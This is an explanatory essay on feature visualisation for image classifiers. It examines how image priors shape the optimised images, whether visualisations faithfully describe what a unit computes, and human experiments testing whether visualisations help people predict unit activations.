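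The simplest priors act on frequency, meaning how quickly brightness and colour change across the picture. Speckle is high-frequency and a clear sky is low-frequency. A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty and blurring the image at every step both suppress speckle, but they also weaken edges, which are legitimate high-frequency content. A bilateral filter weakens edges less because it smooths the image while preserving them. Even then, the visualisation of a unit that detects fine stripes may make the unit seem less specific than it is.

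Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises average activation over these small changes. Speckle tends to depend on the exact alignment of pixels, so it produces a low average activation. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The approach assumes that a unit's real preference should survive small movements. That is plausible for a unit that responds to fur, but the approach would penalise the images preferred by any unit that does depend on exact alignment.

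A third technique uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. The search adjusts the strengths and positions of these waves instead of adjusting pixels. Rescaling the waves beforehand lets the broad ones vary as much as they typically do in natural pictures. The method also corrects for the way colours vary together in the training photographs. The images improve a great deal and form faster.

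It is unclear whether this rescaling counts as a prior, because it adds no penalty and doesn't move the peaks of the objective. *Feature Visualization* doesn't settle the question. The longer runs kept improving, which suggests that the rescaling only speeds up the search, but it still seemed to reduce high frequencies when every other constraint was switched off. The issue is clearer for a unit simple enough to solve by hand.

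### A unit with two inputs

Suppose that a picture consists of only two numbers. The first is the strength of a broad change from light to dark, and the second is the strength of a fine stripe. The unit computes $w \cdot x$ with $w = (3, 4)$, so it is somewhat more sensitive to the stripe. Take $\lambda = 1$ and the penalty

$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x,$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies in natural pictures and how far they vary together. The penalty is large for pictures that would be unusual in nature. A term like this appears in one of the density models that Montavon and colleagues suggest as a replacement for the plain penalty on pixel size.

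At the best image the gradient is zero, so $w - \Sigma^{-1}x = 0$ and

$$x^* = \Sigma w.$$

If $\Sigma$ is the identity, both numbers vary equally and independently, and the image is $(3, 4)$. Suppose instead that natural pictures vary a lot in their broad shading and little in fine stripes, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4,\, 0.25)$. The image becomes $(4 \times 3,\; 0.25 \times 4) = (12, 1)$. The first image has more stripes than shading and the second is almost all shading, although the unit is the same.

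The second image doesn't identify the unit either, because a unit with weights $(12, 1)$ and the identity prior would produce the same picture. Someone who knew $\Sigma$ could undo its effect here by dividing 12 by 4 and 1 by 0.25, but no such division is available for a real unit and a complicated prior. And if natural stripes varied so little that the second entry of $\Sigma$ were 0.0001, the image would be $(12,\, 0.0004)$, and nobody looking at it could tell whether the unit's weight on stripes was 4, 0 or −4. A stronger prior makes images more natural and easier to recognise, but it also makes the differences between units harder to see.

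To see the effect of rescaling on the same unit, write the picture as $x = Az$, with $A = \mathrm{diag}(2,\, 0.5)$, and let the search adjust $z$ with no penalty. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $(6, 2)$, which moves the picture along $(12, 1)$. A search that starts from a blank picture therefore produces the same mixture of shading and stripe as the prior did, however many steps it takes. The match will be looser in a deep network, which is not linear, but the example is still a reason not to treat Fourier optimisation as a neutral way to save time.

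Priors can also add things that the unit has no connection to. Take a unit with weights $(1, 0)$, which makes no use of the second number, and suppose that the two numbers tend to occur together in nature:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The image is $(1,\, 0.8)$. Synthetic images were supposed to avoid the problem with the photograph of a bird on a branch, but this one has the same problem, because a prior that reflects how often birds sit on branches pushes the search towards adding the branch.

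### Priors learned from photographs

The strongest priors come from models trained on large collections of photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, the code, into a picture. Theirs had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity in an upper layer of a classifier called CaffeNet. Their search adjusts the code $y$ and leaves the generator $G$ alone:

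$$\max_{y}\; a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert.$$

The search is limited to images that the generator can produce, and many of the results look close to photographs. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

The standard objection to using a generator, made by *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues among others, is that nobody can tell which parts of an image come from the generator and which from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues had anticipated this objection and trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary categories of photographs and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered categories, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them at random for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third.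 They used the same generator throughout. The units for altered categories gave cut-up, miscoloured or blurry images, while those for ordinary categories often gave whole, sharp and naturally coloured ones.

This is good evidence that the generator does not force every unit into the same mould. The researchers' own conclusion is suitably limited, that the prior is not the only source of these properties. But the alterations were drastic, and all three networks shared the architecture of the one used to train the generator. For other architectures the images got worse, with GoogLeNet's better than those of a 50-layer ResNet. Someone comparing the two networks couldn't easily tell whether the ResNet's units were less distinct or the generator suited it less. (The researchers mention a further possibility, that the gradient degrades on its way through so many layers.)

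Fel and colleagues wanted to make recognisable feature visualisations for large networks without a generator. They noticed that the older Fourier method, applied to a vision transformer, gave images with far more high-frequency content than photographs have. Each wave in a Fourier description has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over the ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. It needs no $\lambda$ and makes only two random changes at each step, cropping the image and adding noise.

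MACO involves no trained image model, but fixing the magnitudes is a severe constraint. In the two-number picture, the sign of each number plays the role of phase. If we fix the sizes at 2 and 0.5, units with weights $(3, 4)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(100, 1)$ all give the same image, $(2,\, 0.5)$. A real picture has thousands of phases and can carry far more information than two signs, but its balance of coarse and fine detail comes from ImageNet, whichever unit we study. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative image, such as one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

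They also measured how much the logit falls when the images are made to look more natural. On a transformer called FlexiViT, leaving out the crops and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the images further from photographs of the category. For the older Fourier recipe, leaving out the random changes raised the average logit from 3.2 to 12.4.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image to match reference photographs instead of maximising activation. The references are either photographs from a category or patches that activate the unit. The method records how their activations are distributed in a few of the network's layers, then changes the new image until its activations are distributed in the same way. A pattern repeated all over the image would produce too many high activations, so repetition mostly disappears. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the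 resulting category images to the right category, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier recipe, even though those older methods maximise the category's own score.

However, a VITAL image partly summarises its reference photographs, so it may share their faults. Görgün and colleagues give the example of photographs that show grass behind a bird when the unit responds to the beak. They use an attribution method to give such background less weight, so the quality of the image depends on how well that method identifies what is relevant to the unit.

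Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture through many small denoising steps, are the most powerful priors so far. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps one of them, Stable Diffusion, fixed and learns a text prompt whose picture activates the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that many features are hard to put into a prompt. Their method does without one and nudges the picture towards higher activation at each denoising step. It aims to draw pictures with probability proportional to

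$$p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable the picture is under the diffusion model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the nudge.

The same notation covers the older methods. Maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is equivalent to maximising $e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, so using a penalty amounts to assuming that natural pictures have probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. Penalising total variation, for instance, amounts to assuming that smooth pictures are more probable. Even a modest penalty therefore involves an assumption about what pictures are like, and that assumption is usually crude.

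Zhou and colleagues also showed that qualitatively different pictures can activate the same feature about equally strongly. They made four pictures for one feature while adding a second aim, that the picture should match a fixed text description. The score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 across the four pictures, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The second aim, not the activation, determined which picture appeared.

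Even the starting image can act as a prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside diffusion models, starts from an image already steered towards the feature. Any part of that image may remain in the final result if changing it would not improve the search objective.

### The unit or the prior?

The best defence of priors is that they confine the search to the kind of input the network was trained on. Training adjusted the weights to handle photographs, so a unit's response to speckle is a side effect, which matters little if the network never receives speckle. Zhou and colleagues argue that natural pictures are a suitable reference because people can inspect them and because the networks are models of natural pictures.

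Consider a unit with a weight of 3 on shading and 4 on stripes. If shading and stripes have variances of 4 and 0.25 in natural pictures, shading contributes $3^2 \times 4 = 36$ to the variance of the unit's activation and stripes contribute $4^2 \times 0.25 = 4$. Shading therefore accounts for 90% of the variation, even though the unit has the larger weight on stripes. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding variance gives the image $(12, 1)$, which is a reasonable account of what usually drives the unit. It is a mistake to read that image as showing what the unit computes, which is correctly described by the weights $(3, 4)$.

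How strong a prior a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Montavon and colleagues show that adding a prior term, $\log p(x)$, to the log probability of a category gives the most likely picture for that category, apart from modelling errors. This suits someone who trusts the network and hopes to learn about the category, for whom too weak a prior is the greater danger. Someone checking the network for faults should worry more about a prior that fits the photographs too closely, because it can hide the faults. Montavon and colleagues suggest that a mild preference for natural colours can be enough for this purpose. A researcher studying an unfamiliar unit is usually closer to the second case, which is a reason not to use the most photographic method available. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that affects the model's output but does not look natural.

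Visualising the same unit with different priors would help to separate the two readings. If the images for unit 143 show fur with a smoothness penalty, with MACO and with a diffusion model, the fur is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them, although priors built from the same photographs could still share a bias.

The experiment with cut-up photographs kept the prior and changed the unit. Nguyen and colleagues used the same approach to find out why some of their images did not show whole objects in a standard pose. Only 2% of the school bus photographs in the training set showed a whole bus in such a pose. When they moved those photographs into a separate category and trained a new network, the images generated for the new category's unit showed entire buses, with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore draw whole buses, and the earlier images had lacked them because of the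 training photographs. A stricter control would be to run the same search on an untrained network. Any recognisable dogs in the results would have to come from the prior, because the network would never have processed a photograph.

The most direct comparison is to edit the finished image and measure the activation again. In the image $(1,\, 0.8)$, deleting the second number leaves the activation at exactly 1, so that number came from the prior. In $(12, 1)$, deleting the stripe lowers the activation from 40 to 36, and deleting the shading lowers it to 4. This test doesn't require knowing $\Sigma$, and on a real image each edit takes one more run of the network, but the result is reliable only if the edit doesn't introduce new patterns. The test can show that the eyes in a picture contribute nothing to the activation, but checking whether the unit responds to ordinary photographs for the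 same reasons requires testing the photographs themselves.

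## Is the image faithful to what the unit does?

Editing an image shows which parts of that one image matter. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim, such as that a unit responds to fur wherever it appears. That claim can be wrong even if every part of the image contributes to the activation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reaches its predictions. They had in mind explanations of single predictions by language-processing systems, so the definition needs some adjustment for a unit in an image network. A unit assigns an activation to every possible image. A description of the unit is faithful to the extent that it gets this assignment right, including what raises the activation, what lowers it and what makes no difference.

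Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an interpretation. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce plausible text, but nothing ensures that the text matches the model's calculations. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend. They conclude that people's opinions of an interpretation are no evidence of its faithfulness, since anyone who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model.

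If users make better decisions with an explanation, that is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

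Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Like Rudin, they hold that an interpretation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Does the picture depend on the network at all?

An interpretation of a network should at least change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests, which they built for saliency maps rather than feature visualisations. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on simple images, such as handwritten digits, with shuffled labels that it could only memorise, and compared its maps with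 those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for a category from evidence against it, no longer matched the original. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using a trained network. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for evidence about the network.

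Adebayo and colleagues say that their tests apply to any explanation method. A feature visualisation ought to pass the first test more easily than a saliency map does, because a search that starts from noise has no photograph whose outlines could show through, though a strong image prior can still supply some of the content. But passing the test only shows that a method depends on the network's weights, and such a method can still discard most of the information about what a unit computes.

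### One image for three units

Suppose again that a picture consists of two numbers. This time both lie between 0 and 1, with $x_1$ the amount of fur and $x_2$ the amount of wheel. Three units compute

$$3x_1, \qquad \max(3x_1,\, 2x_2), \qquad 3x_1 - 2x_2 .$$

A researcher looks for the image that maximises each unit's activation, with a tiny penalty on the size of the numbers. All three activations are highest when $x_1 = 1$. The wheel makes no difference to $3x_1$, so the penalty sets $x_2$ to 0. It makes no difference to $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$ either once $x_1$ is 1, because $2x_2$ can't exceed 2 and $3x_1$ is already 3. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$, any amount of wheel lowers the activation. The best image is therefore $(1, 0)$ for every unit, with an activation of 3, but other inputs give different results:

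| Input | $3x_1$ | $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$ | $3x_1 - 2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur only, $(1, 0)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wheel only, $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Both, $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The label "fur" completely describes the first unit, but it misses half of what activates the second and leaves out that wheels suppress the third. The search found the true maximum each time, and the activation claim holds for all three units. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, the −2 would become 0, and only a picture with both fur and a wheel would distinguish the first unit from the third.

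The example also shows why faithfulness depends on the inputs. If a picture contains no wheel, all three units compute $3x_1$, and "fur" describes each of them perfectly. If one photograph in a hundred contains a wheel, the description is right for the other ninety-nine. That might be enough for a first look at the unit, but not for someone who wants to know what the network does with cars.

### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

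Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Don't trust your eyes*. They considered functions $f$ that take an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and return an activation between 0 and 1. Their imaginary viewer has more information than a feature visualisation normally provides: the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, and both activations. The viewer can use any rule to predict the activation of every other image from this information. The rule's score is its largest error on any image.

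One rule is always available, which is to predict the midpoint of the range every time. Its error is never more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The theorem implies that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The same holds if the viewer knows that the function consists of straight pieces, or that it only rises or only falls. If the viewer knows that the function is convex (curving upwards like a bowl), the researchers prove only that the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range, so this knowledge might help a little.

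A function of one input is enough to show the main idea of the proof. Suppose the activation is lowest, 0, when the input is 0 and highest, 1, when the input is 1. One function could stay at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climb to 1. Another could climb to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5 and then stay there. At 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't even be sure whether the activation there is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. (The flat stretches leave ties for the highest and lowest points, but a very slight slope removes them and hardly changes the gap.)

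The viewer can always predict everything for only two kinds of function in their list: constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function can change also helps with the easier question, if the limit is low enough. With two inputs, even a straight-line function can be ambiguous. For example, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ both have their maximum of 3 at $(1, 0)$ and their minimum of −2 at $(0, 1)$, but at $(1, 1)$ they give 1 and 0. This ambiguity comes from the hard limits on the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that without these limits the best direction for such a unit is proportional to its weights, and that a penalty on the image might make the unit recoverable even with the limits. The earlier image $(3, 4)$, which matched its unit's weights exactly, was made with such a penalty and no limits.

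The theorem concerns the worst case in two respects. A rule fails if it is badly wrong about a single image, even one that no camera would produce. The second unit, which defeats the rule, only has to be possible, and the proof doesn't show that training on photographs would produce it. One of the classes in the theorem does consist of networks that fit their training data, but Geirhos and colleagues choose the data to suit the function the proof needs. They accept the worst-case limitation and leave the average case as an open problem, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which ordinary training could easily learn.

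So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on the images alone, but good guesses about most real units may still be possible if those units tend to be simple in some helpful way. Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this in 84 units of InceptionV1, using measurements from earlier work by two of them on how well people could interpret these units. For each unit, they ran the usual search from natural examples and recorded how sharply its direction turned between steps, assuming that a simpler unit would give a straighter path. Units whose searches turned less at the beginning were somewhat easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right.

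### Concepts that lower the activation

Real networks often contain units like $3x_1 - 2x_2$, whose activation falls when one of their inputs rises. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and something else that raises its activation when the concept is missing.

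Standard feature visualisation handles these neurons badly. The search removes whatever suppresses the activation, so a suppressing concept doesn't appear in the image. A concept that has no effect on the activation doesn't appear either, so a viewer can't tell the two cases apart.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a tiny network that they trained to decide whether a picture of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. The patches that most activated the "no green pixel" output contained red and blue pixels, which supply the positive part of the activation. Someone looking only at these patches would not learn that green mattered. The least activating patches contained the green pixel. They also showed that red and blue pixels unexpectedly suppressed the other output, even though those pixels carried no information about the right answer.

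The proposed remedy has two parts. One is to search for the image that minimises the unit's value, measured before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. *Feature Visualization* had already tried minimisation in 2017, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. They add the interpretation of the result as a set of concepts whose absence matters.

The other part is an unusual use of attribution. Researchers normally explain the "Irish setter" score on photographs of Irish setters, but those are unlikely to contain a spaniel's snout, so no attribution method can mark it. Hesse and colleagues compute attributions for the same score on photographs from other categories, where the snout is present and should appear as evidence against "Irish setter". They warn that attributions can be noisy and that a negative value alone doesn't prove that a neuron encodes an absence.

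To measure the effect in full-sized classifiers, they took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in the final layer before the classification step, and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch that had given the channel one of its lowest activations. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

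The low-activation patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 of VGG19's channels and on 2,036 of ResNet-50's 2,048. These high counts are not very surprising, because almost any unit with negative weights will have some input that lowers its activation, and a significant effect need not be large. The content of the patches is more informative. In the channels shown, the suppressing patches come from categories close to the one the channel is important for. For example, one channel that helps the network recognise border collies responds less when features of a Leonberger, another dog breed, are present.

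This experiment used patches from photographs, so it supports the general claim about absences more directly than it supports the use of optimised minimum images. Those images may be affected by the same noise and priors as maximum images.

A further experiment, by Hesse and colleagues, shows that an account that omits absences can be seriously incomplete. They trained a network on pictures of skin lesions after adding a colourful patch to every benign one. They then applied a standard correction that penalises the network for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The network still treated the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers put patches on the malignant lesions instead, it recognised only 17% of them as malignant. Extending the correction to the patch's absence raised this to 43%. An image optimised for "malignant" would probably contain no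 patch, but few viewers would notice that it was missing.

### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Even an image that suggests the right description might activate the unit in an unusual way. A photograph might raise a "cat" score through units that respond to paws and ears, while the visualisation raises it through other units. To test for this, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that photographs and visualisations produce in each layer of an ordinary InceptionV1. They used the output units because each has a known category.

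They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a layer's activations have the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They rescaled it so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 the similarity between photographs of different categories. A complete comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they chose ten categories at random, made ten visualisations of each, and sampled from the possible pairs of images.

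In the first two thirds of the network, visualisations of a category were roughly as dissimilar to photographs of that category as photographs of other categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures gave the same result.

A reviewer wondered whether the visualisations scored badly only because they differ from the training data, so the researchers repeated the baseline comparisons with photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's categories. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than a visualisation and an ordinary photograph of its category. The visualisations may be further from the training data than these photographs, but that would be a weak defence of them.

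Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The comparison includes all the activity in a layer, and much of that activity may have little influence on the output unit. If a cat in a photograph activates the unit, a visualisation that isolates the cause should leave out the sofa behind the cat, and that omission alone makes the image less similar to a photograph. The rescaling may also exaggerate small differences in some layers. The researchers had to exclude a few layers in which photographs of the same category were almost no more alike than photographs of different categories. A better test would weight each unit by how much it contributes to the output.

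The result for the middle layers is harder to explain away. Researchers often describe those layers as responding to parts of objects. If the "cat" image worked by showing the parts that photographs of cats show, it should produce at least some of the same activity there. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that it does, at least for output units and the version of the method that the researchers tested. The experiment didn't cover hidden units such as unit 143, which have fewer layers below them.

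*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the comparison and also finds that conventional visualisations do poorly. It introduces a method that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever the unit responds to. By this measure, the resulting images were more similar to photographs than the photographs were to each other. This is an improvement in one respect, but starting from a photograph makes a high score much easier to achieve. Geirhos and colleagues themselves describe how an image could pass the comparison and still mislead. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would produce the right kind of activity in every layer, but viewers would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

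### How much the replies achieve

One reply to these criticisms is that nobody meant a peak to describe a whole function. This is partly true. Erhan and colleagues called the optimised pattern a "first-order representation", and Olah and colleagues said that feature visualisation would never be enough on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg would also have some sympathy with this reply, since they think it unproductive to keep disproving methods with counterexamples when every method has them.

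But other descriptions have been less modest. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presented the technique as helping to answer what a network detects, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* introduces it as a direct way to probe "what a neuron or channel has learned". More importantly, anyone who looks at an image and says that the unit detects fur is making a claim about inputs far from the peak. The reply holds for the modest claim that the image activates the unit, but not for the selectivity claim that people usually want to make.

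Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, while its accuracy on photographs barely changes. One reply is that researchers mostly study networks that nobody has tampered with, and results from altered networks may not carry over to them. This is largely a good reply to the demonstration, which Geirhos and colleagues present mainly as a proof of concept. But a regulator inspecting a company's model couldn't rely on it, because the company might have altered the model. The reply also doesn't apply to the comparison of layers, which used an unaltered network. It is less clear whether it works against the theorem, which applies to ordinary networks but doesn't show how often training produces a misleading unit.

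The most constructive reply is to add images. Minimising the three units from earlier, with the same tiny penalty, gives $(0, 0)$ for $3x_1$ and for $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$, but $(0, 1)$ for $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The minimum shows that the wheel suppresses the third unit, as Hesse and colleagues would expect, but it doesn't distinguish the other two. The theorem still applies, because it already assumes that the viewer sees both the maximum and the minimum.

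Photographs that produce middling activations can distinguish the remaining two units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* uses natural examples chosen at random from ten equal bands between zero and a feature's highest observed activation, because the top examples alone can give a false impression of what the feature responds to. With $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$, some photographs with an activation of about 2 could show a wheel and no fur. With $3x_1$, all of them would show a moderate amount of fur. An optimised image would not help here. A search for the smallest image with an activation of exactly 2 would return $(2/3, 0)$ for all three units.

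Repeating the ordinary search from different starting points can also help. For $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$, a third of random starting points lead to $(0, 1)$, because when the wheel term is larger, a small increase in fur doesn't change the activation. The search stops there with an activation of 2. A researcher who keeps only the image with the highest activation discards the evidence that the unit responds to wheels.

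Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorem extends to any method that shows only a limited number of peaks, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ, even near those points. They are right, but the same objection applies to any finite set of observations. Extra images can make a description much more likely to be right without guaranteeing it. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining it with other methods, including natural examples. Olah and colleagues did this with unit 143 when they formed a guess from the images and then checked it against photographs.

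Such a check depends on which photographs the collection contains. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, a researcher can tell $3x_1$ from $3x_1 - 2x_2$ only by using a photograph with both fur and a wheel, and the collection may have very few of these. The researcher may have to make one, for example by pasting a wheel into the corner of a photograph of a dog.

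## Does the image help people predict the unit's behaviour?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a picture they haven't seen. This is a weaker demand than Lipton's simulatability, because the person only has to get the answer right, not the steps that lead to it. Researchers can also test it easily, by showing people a unit's feature visualisations and counting how often they correctly say which new photographs activate it.

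Researchers based mainly in Tübingen published four papers on such experiments between 2020 and 2024. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel co-wrote all four, so the results are not independent replications of one another.

### Measuring the gain from an explanation

The number of correct answers means little by itself, because people can often guess well without an explanation. If participants choose the right one of two photographs 67% of the time after seeing a visualisation, but would have managed 60% without it, the visualisation has added 7 percentage points. Comparing 67% with the 50% expected from chance would overstate the gain as 17 points.

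Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built their experiments around this comparison. They studied classifiers of film reviews and of personal records (the task was to say whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year), and none of their five explanation methods was feature visualisation, but the design carries over. Their forward simulation test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true answers and the classifier's answers.
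2. They predict the classifier's answers for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the answers for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 measures how much the explanations helped, though seeing the examples a second time might also help a little. The explained examples never appear in the test, because an explanation of a single prediction can reveal that prediction. Participants must answer every item, so a method can't score well by covering only the easy cases. The classifier is wrong on half of the test items, so someone who always gives the correct label scores only 50%.

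In a second test, counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the classifier's answer, and predict the answer for an altered version of the input.

Hase and Bansal found few clear benefits in 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. LIME, which approximates the classifier near one input by a weighted sum of a few features, raised the students' accuracy on the personal records by 11 points, from an average baseline of 71%. A method that compares the input with a similar known case raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by almost 10 points, from 63%. Most of the other estimates were small, with margins of error of around ten points, so those methods might help moderately or not at all.

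Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the classifier's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct predictions.

### Which photograph activates the unit more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues describe what they believe was the first experiment on how well people can predict the activations of hidden units. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activates a particular channel of InceptionV1. The correct photograph was roughly the hundredth most activating in a set of 50,000, and the other was among the 20 least activating.

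In two of the three conditions, participants saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that produce low activation. In one of these conditions, the images were visualisations made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, by maximising and minimising the activation. In the other, they were photographs. The third condition had no reference images.

Ten people familiar with this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with visualisations, 92% with photographs and close to 50% without reference images. The visualisations helped a great deal, but the photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

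The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and a partly different set of channels. With the same eighteen reference images per trial, participants scored 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 64% and 73%. The 72% score for visualisations was ten points lower than in the first experiment, while the score for photographs barely changed. The size of the benefit from visualisations is therefore uncertain, but participants scored higher with photographs in both experiments.

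The researchers picked nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment because their visualisations looked interpretable. People did better with photographs on these channels too, so the result did not depend on an unlucky choice of channels.

The averages hide large differences between units. For unit 451 of layer mixed4d, four of the ten participants answered correctly with visualisations and nine with photographs. For unit 844 of mixed5b, nine answered correctly with visualisations and four with photographs. Ten answers are too few to establish much about one unit, but the result for unit 844 is a reason not to discard visualisations altogether. The photographs for that unit were varied, and participants may not have seen what they had in common.

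Borowski and colleagues also noticed that the visualisations activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Participants were therefore predicting ordinary responses from images that produced responses far outside the ordinary range. Stopping the search early, when activation reached the level that photographs produce, did not solve the problem, because the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

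### Can people tell the cause from what accompanies it?

Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are also photographs. In the earlier example, a unit responds only to the grass in photographs of cows. A participant shown those photographs could match cows with cows and be right every time without noticing the grass. A visualisation that isolated the cause would show grass and no cow, which gives the participant less to match. Participants may therefore do better with photographs because they can match whatever usually accompanies the cause.

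Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. This is a good reply if the goal is only to predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't help explain why the unit responds.

A year later, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the defence directly. If visualisations show what causes a unit's activation, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

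The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it had the least effect in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. The instructions described this as the image a machine would favour, so participants didn't need to know anything about neural networks.

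Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred except for the most important area | 66–67% for each group |

All the groups given reference images did significantly better than the group without them. But the visualisations had no measurable advantage over photographs, even in a task where one should have appeared. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

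Simple rules that did not use the reference images came close to these scores. Choosing the copy that left the main object most visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast. Participants could therefore have achieved much of their accuracy by guessing that units respond to prominent objects.

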